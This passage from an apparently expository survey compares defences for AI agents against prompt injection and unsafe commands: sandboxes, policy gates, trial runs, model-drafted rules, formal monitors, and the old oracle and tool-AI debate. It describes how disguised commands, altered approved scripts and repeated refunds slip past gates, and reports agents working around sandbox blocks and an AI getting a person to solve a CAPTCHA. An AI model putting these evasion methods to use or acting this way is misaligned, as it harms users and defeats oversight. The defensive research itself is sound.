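The comparison between 86.2% and 18.5% slightly favors SA-CUA, because software replaced 14 vague requests with clearer ones for SA-CUA, while the CaMeL version had to work with the originals. Before SA-CUA starts, a model checks whether the request is specific enough for later endorsements. A request to "follow the instructions on screen", for instance, goes back to the user because nothing outside the screen could confirm the values. Without those 14 requests, the gap barely changes, with SA-CUA at about 91% and the CaMeL version at 23%.

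A more serious limitation is that Seip and colleagues used the tasks with attacks to develop the ways of endorsing values. The two task sets without attacks come unchanged from other researchers and are probably a better guide to ordinary use. On these, SA-CUA completed little more than half as many tasks as the unguarded agent. A stronger planner, GPT-5.6-Luna, raised its OSWorld score to 38.9% but made no difference on the ten websites.

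Nikolić and colleagues had reported almost no loss on the same websites. They used different models, but their method also hides much less of the page and accepts the reader's restricted answers without endorsement. Seip and colleagues tested how much this leniency weakens security by switching off endorsement and the gate and letting the planner see the restricted answers. In a single run, 1.5% of the attacks on the software tasks and 3.8% of the attacks with false values succeeded. Masking therefore provides most of the protection. Endorsement stops the few attacks that need only a false value, which matters when someone is paying a bill or sending a confidential file.

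Many of the lost tasks have no trusted evidence to check against. In one, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a supermarket using the correct account number, which appears only in an untrusted part of the page. In others, the agent can't find the button for sorting flights by price because SA-CUA has covered it. Among the tasks with false values, those in the email program Thunderbird were the hardest. SA-CUA completed only 8% of them with Qwen3.8-27B, because they take many steps in a mailbox where most of the text is blacked out. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent, which cost 4.2 times as much when the provider charges less for repeated text. Most of the extra tokens were instructions on how to use its tools.

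SA-CUA's protection depends on a list of trusted websites and email contacts that the user draws up once. The design assumes that the operators of those sites are honest, that nobody has broken into the sites, and that attackers can therefore act only through posts, messages and files. In the tests, the list had to include GitHub, despite all its user-written content. The design protects only the integrity of the agent's actions and doesn't track secrets, so the planner could still put confidential information in a public post.

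## When the proposal is itself a program

A gate can't predict what a click will do without information about what is on the screen. Programming agents mostly act through shell commands, lines of text that start other programs, and the full text of a command often isn't enough to predict its effect either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs steps defined in a project file called the Makefile. The same command deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its entire history in another.

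A rule has little to check in a `make` command, as with a click, because the command names no files. A gate that permits the command also allows everything in the Makefile, limited only by what the agent's account can do on that computer.

### Why reading the program is not enough

The gate could also read the Makefile and every script it starts. But no checker can always work out from a program's text what the program will do. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program would delete the user's source code. For any calculation P that touches no files, we could write a program that runs P and then deletes the source code. This program deletes the code exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every P.

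Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

A gate can still check programs within the limits of the theorem. It can judge many programs correctly and refuse the rest, though some of those it refuses will be harmless. It can also accept only programs written in a restricted form that makes checking possible.

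Most current filters are cruder and compare the command with a list of patterns. Codex ships with 120 such rules and GitHub Copilot with 122. A list can miss a command that has the same effect as a listed one, and a command's effect can depend on where it runs. Such filters contributed to 52 of the 290 reports of trouble in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Developers have three alternatives to predicting what a program will do. They can offer the agent a closed list of operations, limit what any program can affect, or run the program somewhere its effects can be undone.

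### A closed list of operations

Typed operations are the menu design with more options. Each is a form with fixed blanks, such as "delete a file" followed by the file's full path, so the gate can check the path against its policy without interpreting a shell command.

Programming consists largely of running programs. "Run the tests" can be an item on the list, but it executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have written them. Leaving such items off the list is safer, but an agent that can't run tests or builds is much less useful.

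*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes a compromise called TACIT. The agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a file, command or network connection without permission. TACIT wraps secret data so that only functions without side effects can process it. The compiler also rejects harmless programs that break its rules, so it doesn't contradict Rice's theorem.

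In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output when the wrapper was on. With it off, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% with MiniMax M2.5. The restriction only slightly reduced the number of problems solved. On 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. But the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover what outside commands do once a Scala program starts them, so the paper recommends adding a sandbox.

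### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox can restrict a program that nobody understands. The operating system blocks certain actions, such as writing outside one folder, no matter which program attempts them.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much less work programming agents complete when their permissions are restricted. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work done by typing commands. Under the strictest policy, an agent had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only about 200 approved internet domains. Every agent completed fewer tasks under this policy, and the drop ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%, with the largest increase for Grok 4.5.

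Seven of the tasks require something the strict policy forbids, so no agent could have completed them. These are the average results on the other 82:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

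Losing administrator rights accounts for most of the drop. The agents rarely gave up when the system blocked an action. They looked for another way to do the job, often building a missing tool from source, and some ran out of time.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strict policy. It did for 50 of the tasks, and the agents' success rate on those barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving its routine jobs to an agent, a company could run them in the planned sandbox itself to find out which ones the agent will fail more often there.

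The agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them through error messages. Prudentia with GPT-5 did better when it was given its gate's policy, so describing the sandbox to the agents might help them complete some of the tasks they failed under the restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions reduce task completion, not how many attacks they stop.

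Not every programming agent has a sandbox. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agents, Claude Code's sandbox was optional in July 2026 and OpenCode had none. Users also switch sandboxes off. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports of trouble, often because they blocked ordinary tests and builds. Several products then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push people to disable the sandbox altogether. Even a suitable sandbox does not protect the files inside it, which include the project the agent is working on.

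### Running the command first

Nobody has to predict a command's effects if the software can run it, look at what happened, and undo it. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record of what happened to a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
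4. An approver compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If not, the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

To test this, they wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary command starts a tool that secretly destroys files. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Claude Code's auto mode, which judges the text, reduced this to 62.7%, and Caper to 7.8%.

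Without a report of the observed effects, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it could not tell the twins from the dangerous versions. It blocked just as many when a model predicted the effects from the files, but only 1.0% when it received the observed effects.

Caper did less well on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks. It cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks completed without harm also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, as the agent declined or paused more often.

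Caper's approver is a language model, so authority still rests with a model. Ordinary code could make some of the decisions, since a rule such as "delete nothing outside the build folder" is easy to apply to a list of deleted files. But deleting the same file can be correct for one request and harmful for another, so Wu and colleagues left the judgement to a model.

The file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with this layer and 98% without it, and average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with the layer.

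Undoing file changes is also fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of about four milliseconds. Effects outside the computer are harder to reverse. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that if an agent rents a cloud server, the software must send the provider a separate request to shut it down. Sending an email can't be reversed this way, and neither can disclosing a secret once someone has read it. Caper therefore cuts off the network during the trial, so a task that needs a live outside service can't run there as usual.

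### A gate and a sandbox together

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how much protection comes from judging proposals and how much from confinement. The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action. An auditor reviews the log afterwards. The planner can submit a shell command or a typed operation, but can't write to the gate, the rules or the log.

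Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 legitimate operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 dangerous ones in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the attack success rate covers the other 117. Jing compared eight versions of the system and gives main results for six:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate operations refused |
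|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Typed operations only | 22.2% (of 18) | 0% |
| Full gate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate that also rechecks the file before running it | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox. The gate let through 36 of the 117 attacks, and the sandbox stopped 27 of those. Many of them described a forbidden action in unusual words, which can get past a rule about text but doesn't affect a rule about which files a process may change.

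The sandbox also caused all of the wrongful refusals. Jing traces them to a temporary folder where the gate allowed work but the sandbox did not. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries might therefore recover much of the lost work. With only 54 legitimate cases, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be from about 5% to 22%.

The 7.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, or 7.6%. The similar rates are a coincidence, because the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, which the sandbox permits, and one deleted a file outside it. More convincing evidence comes from 88 attack commands that Jing tried with the real sandbox both on and off. Of these, 45 ran only when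 it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

The headline figure also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. For these, Jing gives a false-allow rate of 23.0% for the final version, which matches 17 of those 74 cases. Jing counts every request for approval as granted, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve itself, so some of the 17 may be requests that a person would have refused.

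### Approving the exact bytes, once

Suppose the gate approves a script called tidy.py, and the file changes before the executor runs it. If the approval covers only the name or the stated purpose, the executor will run code nobody has checked. Jing's first version had this flaw. In a live test, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file Jing had planted.

The remedy is a hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file. The gate records the hash when it approves the script, and the executor computes the hash again just before running the script. If one character has changed, the two codes differ and the executor does not run the script. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of approval attacks, up from 61.3%, and none of the seven altered scripts ran.

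An approval must also expire after one use. Permission to delete yesterday's log file should not still be valid tomorrow, when a different file may have the same name. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. The system blocked all of them once the executor recorded each approval as used.

Checking that a script matches the approved version byte for byte doesn't ensure that everything it starts is also unchanged. An approval for `make clean && make` could still match after the Makefile had changed, so the approval would have to cover the Makefile and every tool it calls, or the command would have to run in a sandbox.

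Jing found four faults in the system, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design. In one, a programming error made every request of a certain kind fail. The system counted the failures as refusals, so it seemed stricter when part of it had stopped working. In another, 31% of log entries disappeared when eight processes wrote to the log at once, until Jing added a lock that made the processes take turns.

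### Telling a model to ask first

For comparison, Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge 150 of the cases five times each. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Each model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

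These percentages exaggerate how often the models would have acted without permission. Jing's headline figures count a model as having permitted an action even if it asked for approval first, as instructed. The same rule applies to the gate, but it is especially unfair to models whose only instruction was to ask. The experiment does show that asking for approval provides no protection unless an independent person or program answers.

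The whole study is limited because Jing alone designed the gate, invented the attacks and decided the right answers, and ran everything on one Windows computer. Fixing the cases before testing any version prevented some bias, but the attack rates don't estimate what a real attacker would achieve.

The cases are also single operations, so the 11.1% refusal rate does not measure the loss in completed tasks. If a job took ten operations and each had an independent 11.1% chance of refusal, only 31% of jobs would finish without a refusal. But an agent can often find another permitted route, and refusals with a shared cause tend to occur in the same jobs. Davidovich and colleagues' results on whole tasks are a better guide to the loss.

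### Code that runs after the gate has finished

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a programming assistant among their ten products. It reads documentation online, installs packages and publishes changes to a shared project. The documentation and packages come from strangers and could make the assistant write insecure code, install malicious software or leak data. The researchers consider three designs for the assistant.

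The first requires the user to confirm each sensitive action, which is tiring and removes much of the reason for having an assistant. The second gives the assistant only trusted documentation and code, which is as safe as the choice of sources but makes the assistant much less useful. In the third and safest, a reader turns untrusted documentation into a list of functions and their inputs, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. An instruction hidden in the documentation is unlikely to get through these limits, but the assistant also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The package itself could still be malicious, even if the list describes it accurately.

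Confirmation can also miss a harmful action that a hijacked assistant puts in the code it writes instead of taking itself. The gate treats the proposal as an edit to a text file in the project, which is exactly what the user asked for. A colleague reviews and merges the change, and a week later the code runs on the company's server, with the server's passwords and access to customers' data. The agent's gate and sandbox can't stop the harmful action there. A trial run may miss it too, because it shows only what the program did once in the test environment.

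The merge and the release therefore need their own gates. Tests can be part of these gates, but they mostly check that a program does what it should, not that it does nothing else. Another option is static analysis, which searches a program's text for known kinds of flaw. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares it with actual attacks on 28,984 pieces of AI-written code that did their intended job. Static analysis missed 40% of the code the attacks broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood them, although some of that 27% may have had flaws the attacks didn't trigger.

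At those rates, if 10 of 100 changes were exploitable, static analysis would flag about 30 changes, including only six of the 10 exploitable ones. A gate that refused every flagged change would block about 24 changes that were not exploitable and let four exploitable ones through. Those four would run with whatever access the company had given the finished program, so the principle of least privilege has to apply to the software an agent writes as well as to the agent.

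## Who writes the rules, and which rules code can enforce

To give a program only the access its job requires, someone has to work out what that access is and write it down as rules. A gate can't correct a mistake in those rules, because it permits whatever they permit. Developers can write the rules in advance, the user can write them for each task, or a model can draft them from the user's request.

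### Developers and users

Developers know their tools and their company's obligations, but not what each user will ask for. They can forbid transfers above a certain sum, but they can't decide in advance whether a particular plumber's bill is genuine. Detailed rules also take a long time to get right. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years of work.

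Users know what they want but often express it loosely. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of "all urgent emails". "Urgent" could mean a deadline within 24 hours or a particular label in the mailbox, so even a perfect model would have to ask which the user meant.

Payments suit user-written rules better than most tasks do, because the important limits are a price, a seller and a date. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which users set these limits in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what they have authorised. Users at the checkout sign the exact basket and price, while users who want the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, sign the conditions beforehand.

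The signature lets other parties to the sale check that the conditions came from the user and that nobody has changed them. An agent compromised by an injection can't raise the price limit unless it can sign on the user's behalf. But it still chooses what to buy within the limits. If the mandate allows two tickets for up to $200, a hostile web page could steer the agent to terrible seats at $199.

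### Rules that a model drafts

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's inputs. The gate applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model drafts the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outsiders. It then proposes changes as the agent works.

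In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read emails, look up Slack details and post messages.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
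4. One of the recent emails contains an injected order to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the gate blocks the call.

The same injection might fool the model that updates the policy. To guard against this, a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the software adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when

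A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The approval can come from a person, from fixed rules for each tool, or from a setting that accepts everything.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the completion rate high. The solver contributed little to this, because Shi and colleagues set the system to accept every expansion, as a careless user might. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

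Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks all require replanning. With GPT-4o it completed about an eighth as many tasks as an unprotected agent, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro its completion rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li and colleagues say Progent's permissions start out less accurate and get worse over a long task because AgentDyn has more tools, an average of 33 per task compared with 20 in AgentDojo. The solver may make this worse, since a mistaken restriction takes effect automatically but reversing it requires approval.

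The length of the tasks can't explain the whole drop. If the policy correctly allowed each necessary call 90% of the time, it would allow every call in a three-call task 73% of the time and in a seven-call task 48% of the time. With Progent, GPT-4o lost far more than that on AgentDyn's seven-step tasks but little on AgentDojo's shorter ones, so the individual permissions probably became less accurate too. The number of tools may not be the only reason, because AgentDyn's tasks also depend on instructions that the user never mentioned, which a model can't predict from the request. Li and colleagues also cite Progent under an earlier title, so they may have tested an older version.

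Vague requests cause a similar problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 7 points. It also found that when a request left the choice of action to outside text, the drafted rules often allowed only reading.

### Whether code still decides

One can argue that code still decides which calls are allowed when a model drafts the rules. The gate always makes the same decision about the same call, and instructions in an email can't make it grant an exception. A person can read the rules before the agent starts. The first draft also depends only on the user's request, which an attacker doesn't control, whereas a guard model that reviews each call may have to read hostile text.

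The objection is that whoever writes the rules holds the authority. If the model drafts a rule that allows everything, the gate does no more than the eight-line program that runs every call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that *Progent*'s guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen those rules. Xiang and colleagues likewise object that the model updating Progent's policy reads unfiltered outside text.

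With Progent, code decides some actions and the model decides others. An organisation, a developer and a user can each add permanent rules, ranked by priority, that the model's draft rules can't override. If a company forbids payments above $500 and leaves smaller ones to the model's rules, code blocks a $600 payment, but the model decides whether to allow a $400 one. If the system is set to approve every expansion of permissions, the model can grant the agent new ones at any time, even after reading a prompt injection. If it is set to reject every expansion, an injection can't add a permission, but any mistake in the model's first draft remains.

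Progent's solver limits only how much a new policy allows, so a draft that blocks useful work passes the check. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that also checks whether a policy allows enough. It turns a written document into rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. Before a model writes the final policy, the system sets floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A verifier then checks the policy against both, and conflicts go back for review. The floors protect usefulness and the ceilings protect security, but both come from the same document as the policy. If the system misreads a sentence, the policy can pass the check and still be wrong.

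### A rule whose violation never shows

Some requirements can't be enforced by any gate, however well they are written. In 2000, Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, and every violation of it shows at a definite moment. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, every run that starts with the first i steps of σ also breaks it.

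The limit exists because the monitor can observe only what the program has done so far. It therefore can't let a violation pass on the assumption that a later step will repair it. It also has to act after a finite number of steps.

Code can enforce the rule "Send no message after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it blocks every attempt to send a message.

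A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the customer is eventually answered." However long the agent has been silent, it could still answer tomorrow, so there is never a point at which it has broken the rule. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received it, but the seller can still do nothing.

Adding a deadline doesn't let the monitor guarantee an answer. "Answer within 24 hours" has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor can't prevent it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. The monitor can enforce "answer within ten steps" by halting the agent in time, but the customer still gets no answer.

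Developers can often substitute a weaker rule that a gate can enforce, such as "do not close a customer's request before replying to it". This stops the agent from hiding a neglected request, but not from neglecting it. Schneider's result also covers only monitors that watch and stop. Software that can act on its own could send a standard reply after 23 hours, which would guarantee a reply but not a useful one. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS plans to extend Dogwood, its policy language for agents, with rules about what must eventually happen. Such rules could help a company notice unfinished work, but a gate that can only refuse calls could not make the agent finish it.

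A monitor also cannot enforce non-interference, but for a different reason: the property depends on what the agent would have done with different secrets, and a monitor observes only one run.

### Ten thousand permitted refunds

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $50 per request. An attacker who makes 10,000 requests can collect $500,000 without breaking the rule. A gate that examines each request separately can't prevent this. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns an agent's written instructions into policy code, acknowledges the same limitation for tasks that depend on the order of actions or earlier events.

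The gate needs a memory and a budget. If T is the total refunded so far and B is the budget, the gate permits a refund r only when

r ≤ 50 and T + r ≤ B,

and then adds r to T. With a budget of $500, the attacker gets at most ten full refunds. This rule is a safety property, because the violation would occur at the refund that takes the total past B. It also needs very little storage, which Schneider expected to be true of most practical policies.

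The protection depends on when the total resets to zero. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes rules that cap each session's financial exposure. If an attacker can open 1,000 sessions with a cap of $500 each, the possible loss is $500,000 again, so the shop also needs a total for each customer and one for all customers. If several copies of the gate run at once, two of them could each read a refund total of $450 and approve another $50, bringing the total to $550. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the total in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

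A budget also blocks honest requests. If a faulty product leads hundreds of customers to ask for refunds on the same day, a daily limit small enough to stop a thief will also block many of their refunds. A person would have to look at the cause and decide whether to raise the limit.

AWS writes such rules in Dogwood, which extends Cedar. The policy engine records events during a session and can use them in later decisions, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains. The engine runs outside the agent's code, so the agent can't alter the record. Dogwood can also require that one action happen before another, or that a person approve expensive actions.

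### The same command, allowed once and then refused

A running total doesn't help if the agent copies a secret into an ordinary file and uploads that file later. The gate then has to keep a record of what each file contains. Tether, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2026, does this for agents that run shell commands.

Sistla and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to keep its inventory, servers.csv, away from an outside website but lets an agent upload status reports there. Tether lets the agent upload report.txt and then copy the inventory into that file. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it because report.txt now has the inventory's "sensitive" label.

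Tether doesn't try to predict what a command will do:

1. The software runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records the program's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading.
3. A monitor written in Lean checks the actions against the policy and updates the labels.
4. If the policy permits everything, the software keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

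Wu and colleagues' Caper also runs commands before approving them, but it uses a language model to judge their effects, whereas Tether applies fixed rules. When Tether can't determine whether information moved, it treats the information as having moved. So if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the two have nothing in common.

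The policy for the experiments has 24 rules, enough that a mistake could go unnoticed, so Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees about it in Lean. These hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. A language model helped draft the policy and search for the proofs, and Lean checked the proofs.

The proofs cover the 11 kinds of action but not the step that translates a program's behaviour into them. In early tests, an attacking agent got past Tether 40% of the time, partly because the software did not account for hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, no attack in the test succeeded.

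Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration, and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

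Giving the model Tether's policy made it block fewer harmless runs but also miss more attacks. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task didn't require, and a company might want to know about those changes anyway. Another 17 came from reading secret files, for example when the agent searched every folder for a word.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need something that understands content, which no formal monitor does. For example, an agent that puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data goes. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work. Because the runs were recordings, the agents couldn't try another approach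 after a refusal, so the 4.7% doesn't measure how many tasks would go unfinished.

Tether's memory consists of labels and the agent's privileges. Sistla and colleagues leave action counts and rate limits for future work, so the version they tested would not stop the 10,000 refunds.

### When the rules have to change during the task

In their March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues argue that even a policy written for one task can be out of date before the task ends. In one example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests. The agent then discovers that the service crashes only when real customers use it, and that the evidence is in a log file the policy doesn't cover. The log determines which files the agent needs next. Nobody could have listed those files at the start, and allowing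 access to everything would abandon least privilege.

Progent would treat access to the log as an expansion and ask for approval. That prevents a silent change, but whoever approves it still has to judge whether the log is relevant to the crash. Xiang and colleagues would leave this kind of judgement to a model with restricted input.

One of their proposals is to have a model write a check that ordinary code then applies. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website, the model can write a program that accepts only a number from the revenue cell of the right table. An injected paragraph elsewhere on the page would have no effect, but a false number in that cell would still get through.

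In another proposal, the agent lists the instructions it intends to follow so that software can trace each one to its source. A company could then block all instructions from outside, ask the user about them, or have a model compare them with a structured record of the task. This works only if the list is complete, and hostile text might be written to make the agent omit an instruction.

*Sapien* (2026) builds similar ideas into a policy language. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the system allows a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could still begin a permitted sequence. Where the policy's author can't specify part of the task in advance, the policy contains a placeholder that the system replaces with a smaller policy during the run. Some conditions are written in ordinary language, and a model with a narrow role decides whether they hold.

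Xiang and colleagues would leave other decisions to people. Suppose a developer asks an agent to propose a fix for a newly reported bug, and the report includes a script for reproducing it. Running the script is relevant to the task, but a stranger wrote it and it might steal passwords. Whether to take that risk depends on the developer or the company's policy. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent limit interruptions by asking more questions at the start, as a new human assistant would.

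Proponents of including a model in the design accept that it can't provide a complete guarantee, and aim to make attacks harder. Their case is strongest for open-ended work such as debugging, where each discovery changes what the agent needs. It is weaker for a purchase, where the user usually knows the highest acceptable price and the deadline beforehand and can sign both before the agent reads anything.

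## Whether the arrangement holds for more capable systems

A signed price limit protects a buyer even if the agent is far cleverer than the buyer. Most tests so far cover an easier case, in which the model tries to do what the user asked and strangers try to mislead it. Long before language models could book tickets, researchers were debating whether a machine that could outthink its users would be safe if it could only give answers.

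### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied "oracles", AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human ability, and a system well beyond it could do great harm if its goals were flawed. They found considerable difficulties even with limiting such a system to answering questions. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several that Bostrom described later. An oracle built to give correct answers could improve its accuracy by steering its users towards easy questions, or by making the world simpler to predict. An oracle that works perfectly would still give great power to whoever asks the questions.

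Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this was the wrong picture. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI safety, for neglecting what he called tool AI. The argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky described such a tool as having two steps:

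1. Work out which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action, with its likely results and the alternatives.

Like a tool, an agent first works out which action to take, but its second step is to carry out that action. Programmers can nearly always keep the two steps apart, so Karnofsky expected they could build a very capable AI and leave out the instruction to act. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything.

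A gate belongs exactly where Karnofsky divided the program. He put a person there, but he also allowed a small, predetermined set of safe actions for collecting data. He suggested dropping human review of particular steps once they had proved reliable, and adding these exceptions comes close to writing a policy one rule at a time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing someone a plan is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. Asking for explanations that people can understand creates another problem, because the software then has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader. In one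 commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The software replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky called telling an AI only to make suggestions "just more English" because it doesn't specify what the program computes.

Later systems have supported part of each view. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, as every gate described so far does. But his confidence that a tool would not mislead anyone was based on programs that people write line by line. Developers train language models instead, and training can produce habits that nobody specified. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone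 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. It mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

A tool might also recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most capable resources, so the best plan it can find may involve having the AI itself act. A gate can reject such a plan if proposals aren't allowed to change the policy or the model's permissions, but it can't stop an owner who is persuaded by the plan from changing them by hand.

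### Services and a scientist without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether very capable AI had to be a single agent. He expected a growing range of services that each perform a task, including developing new services, with agents as one product among many. He gave language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe.

Gates work well for narrow services. A translator needs no tools, so its policy can forbid every action without making it less useful. A general assistant needs mail, files and payments, so its policy has to separate good uses of each from bad ones. One general model can do both jobs if the software around it gives each job only the permissions it needs. The difficulty returns when one request needs many services. Moving an elderly parent into a care home might involve medical records, a house sale and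 a dozen contracts, and whatever coordinates those services needs access to nearly all of them.

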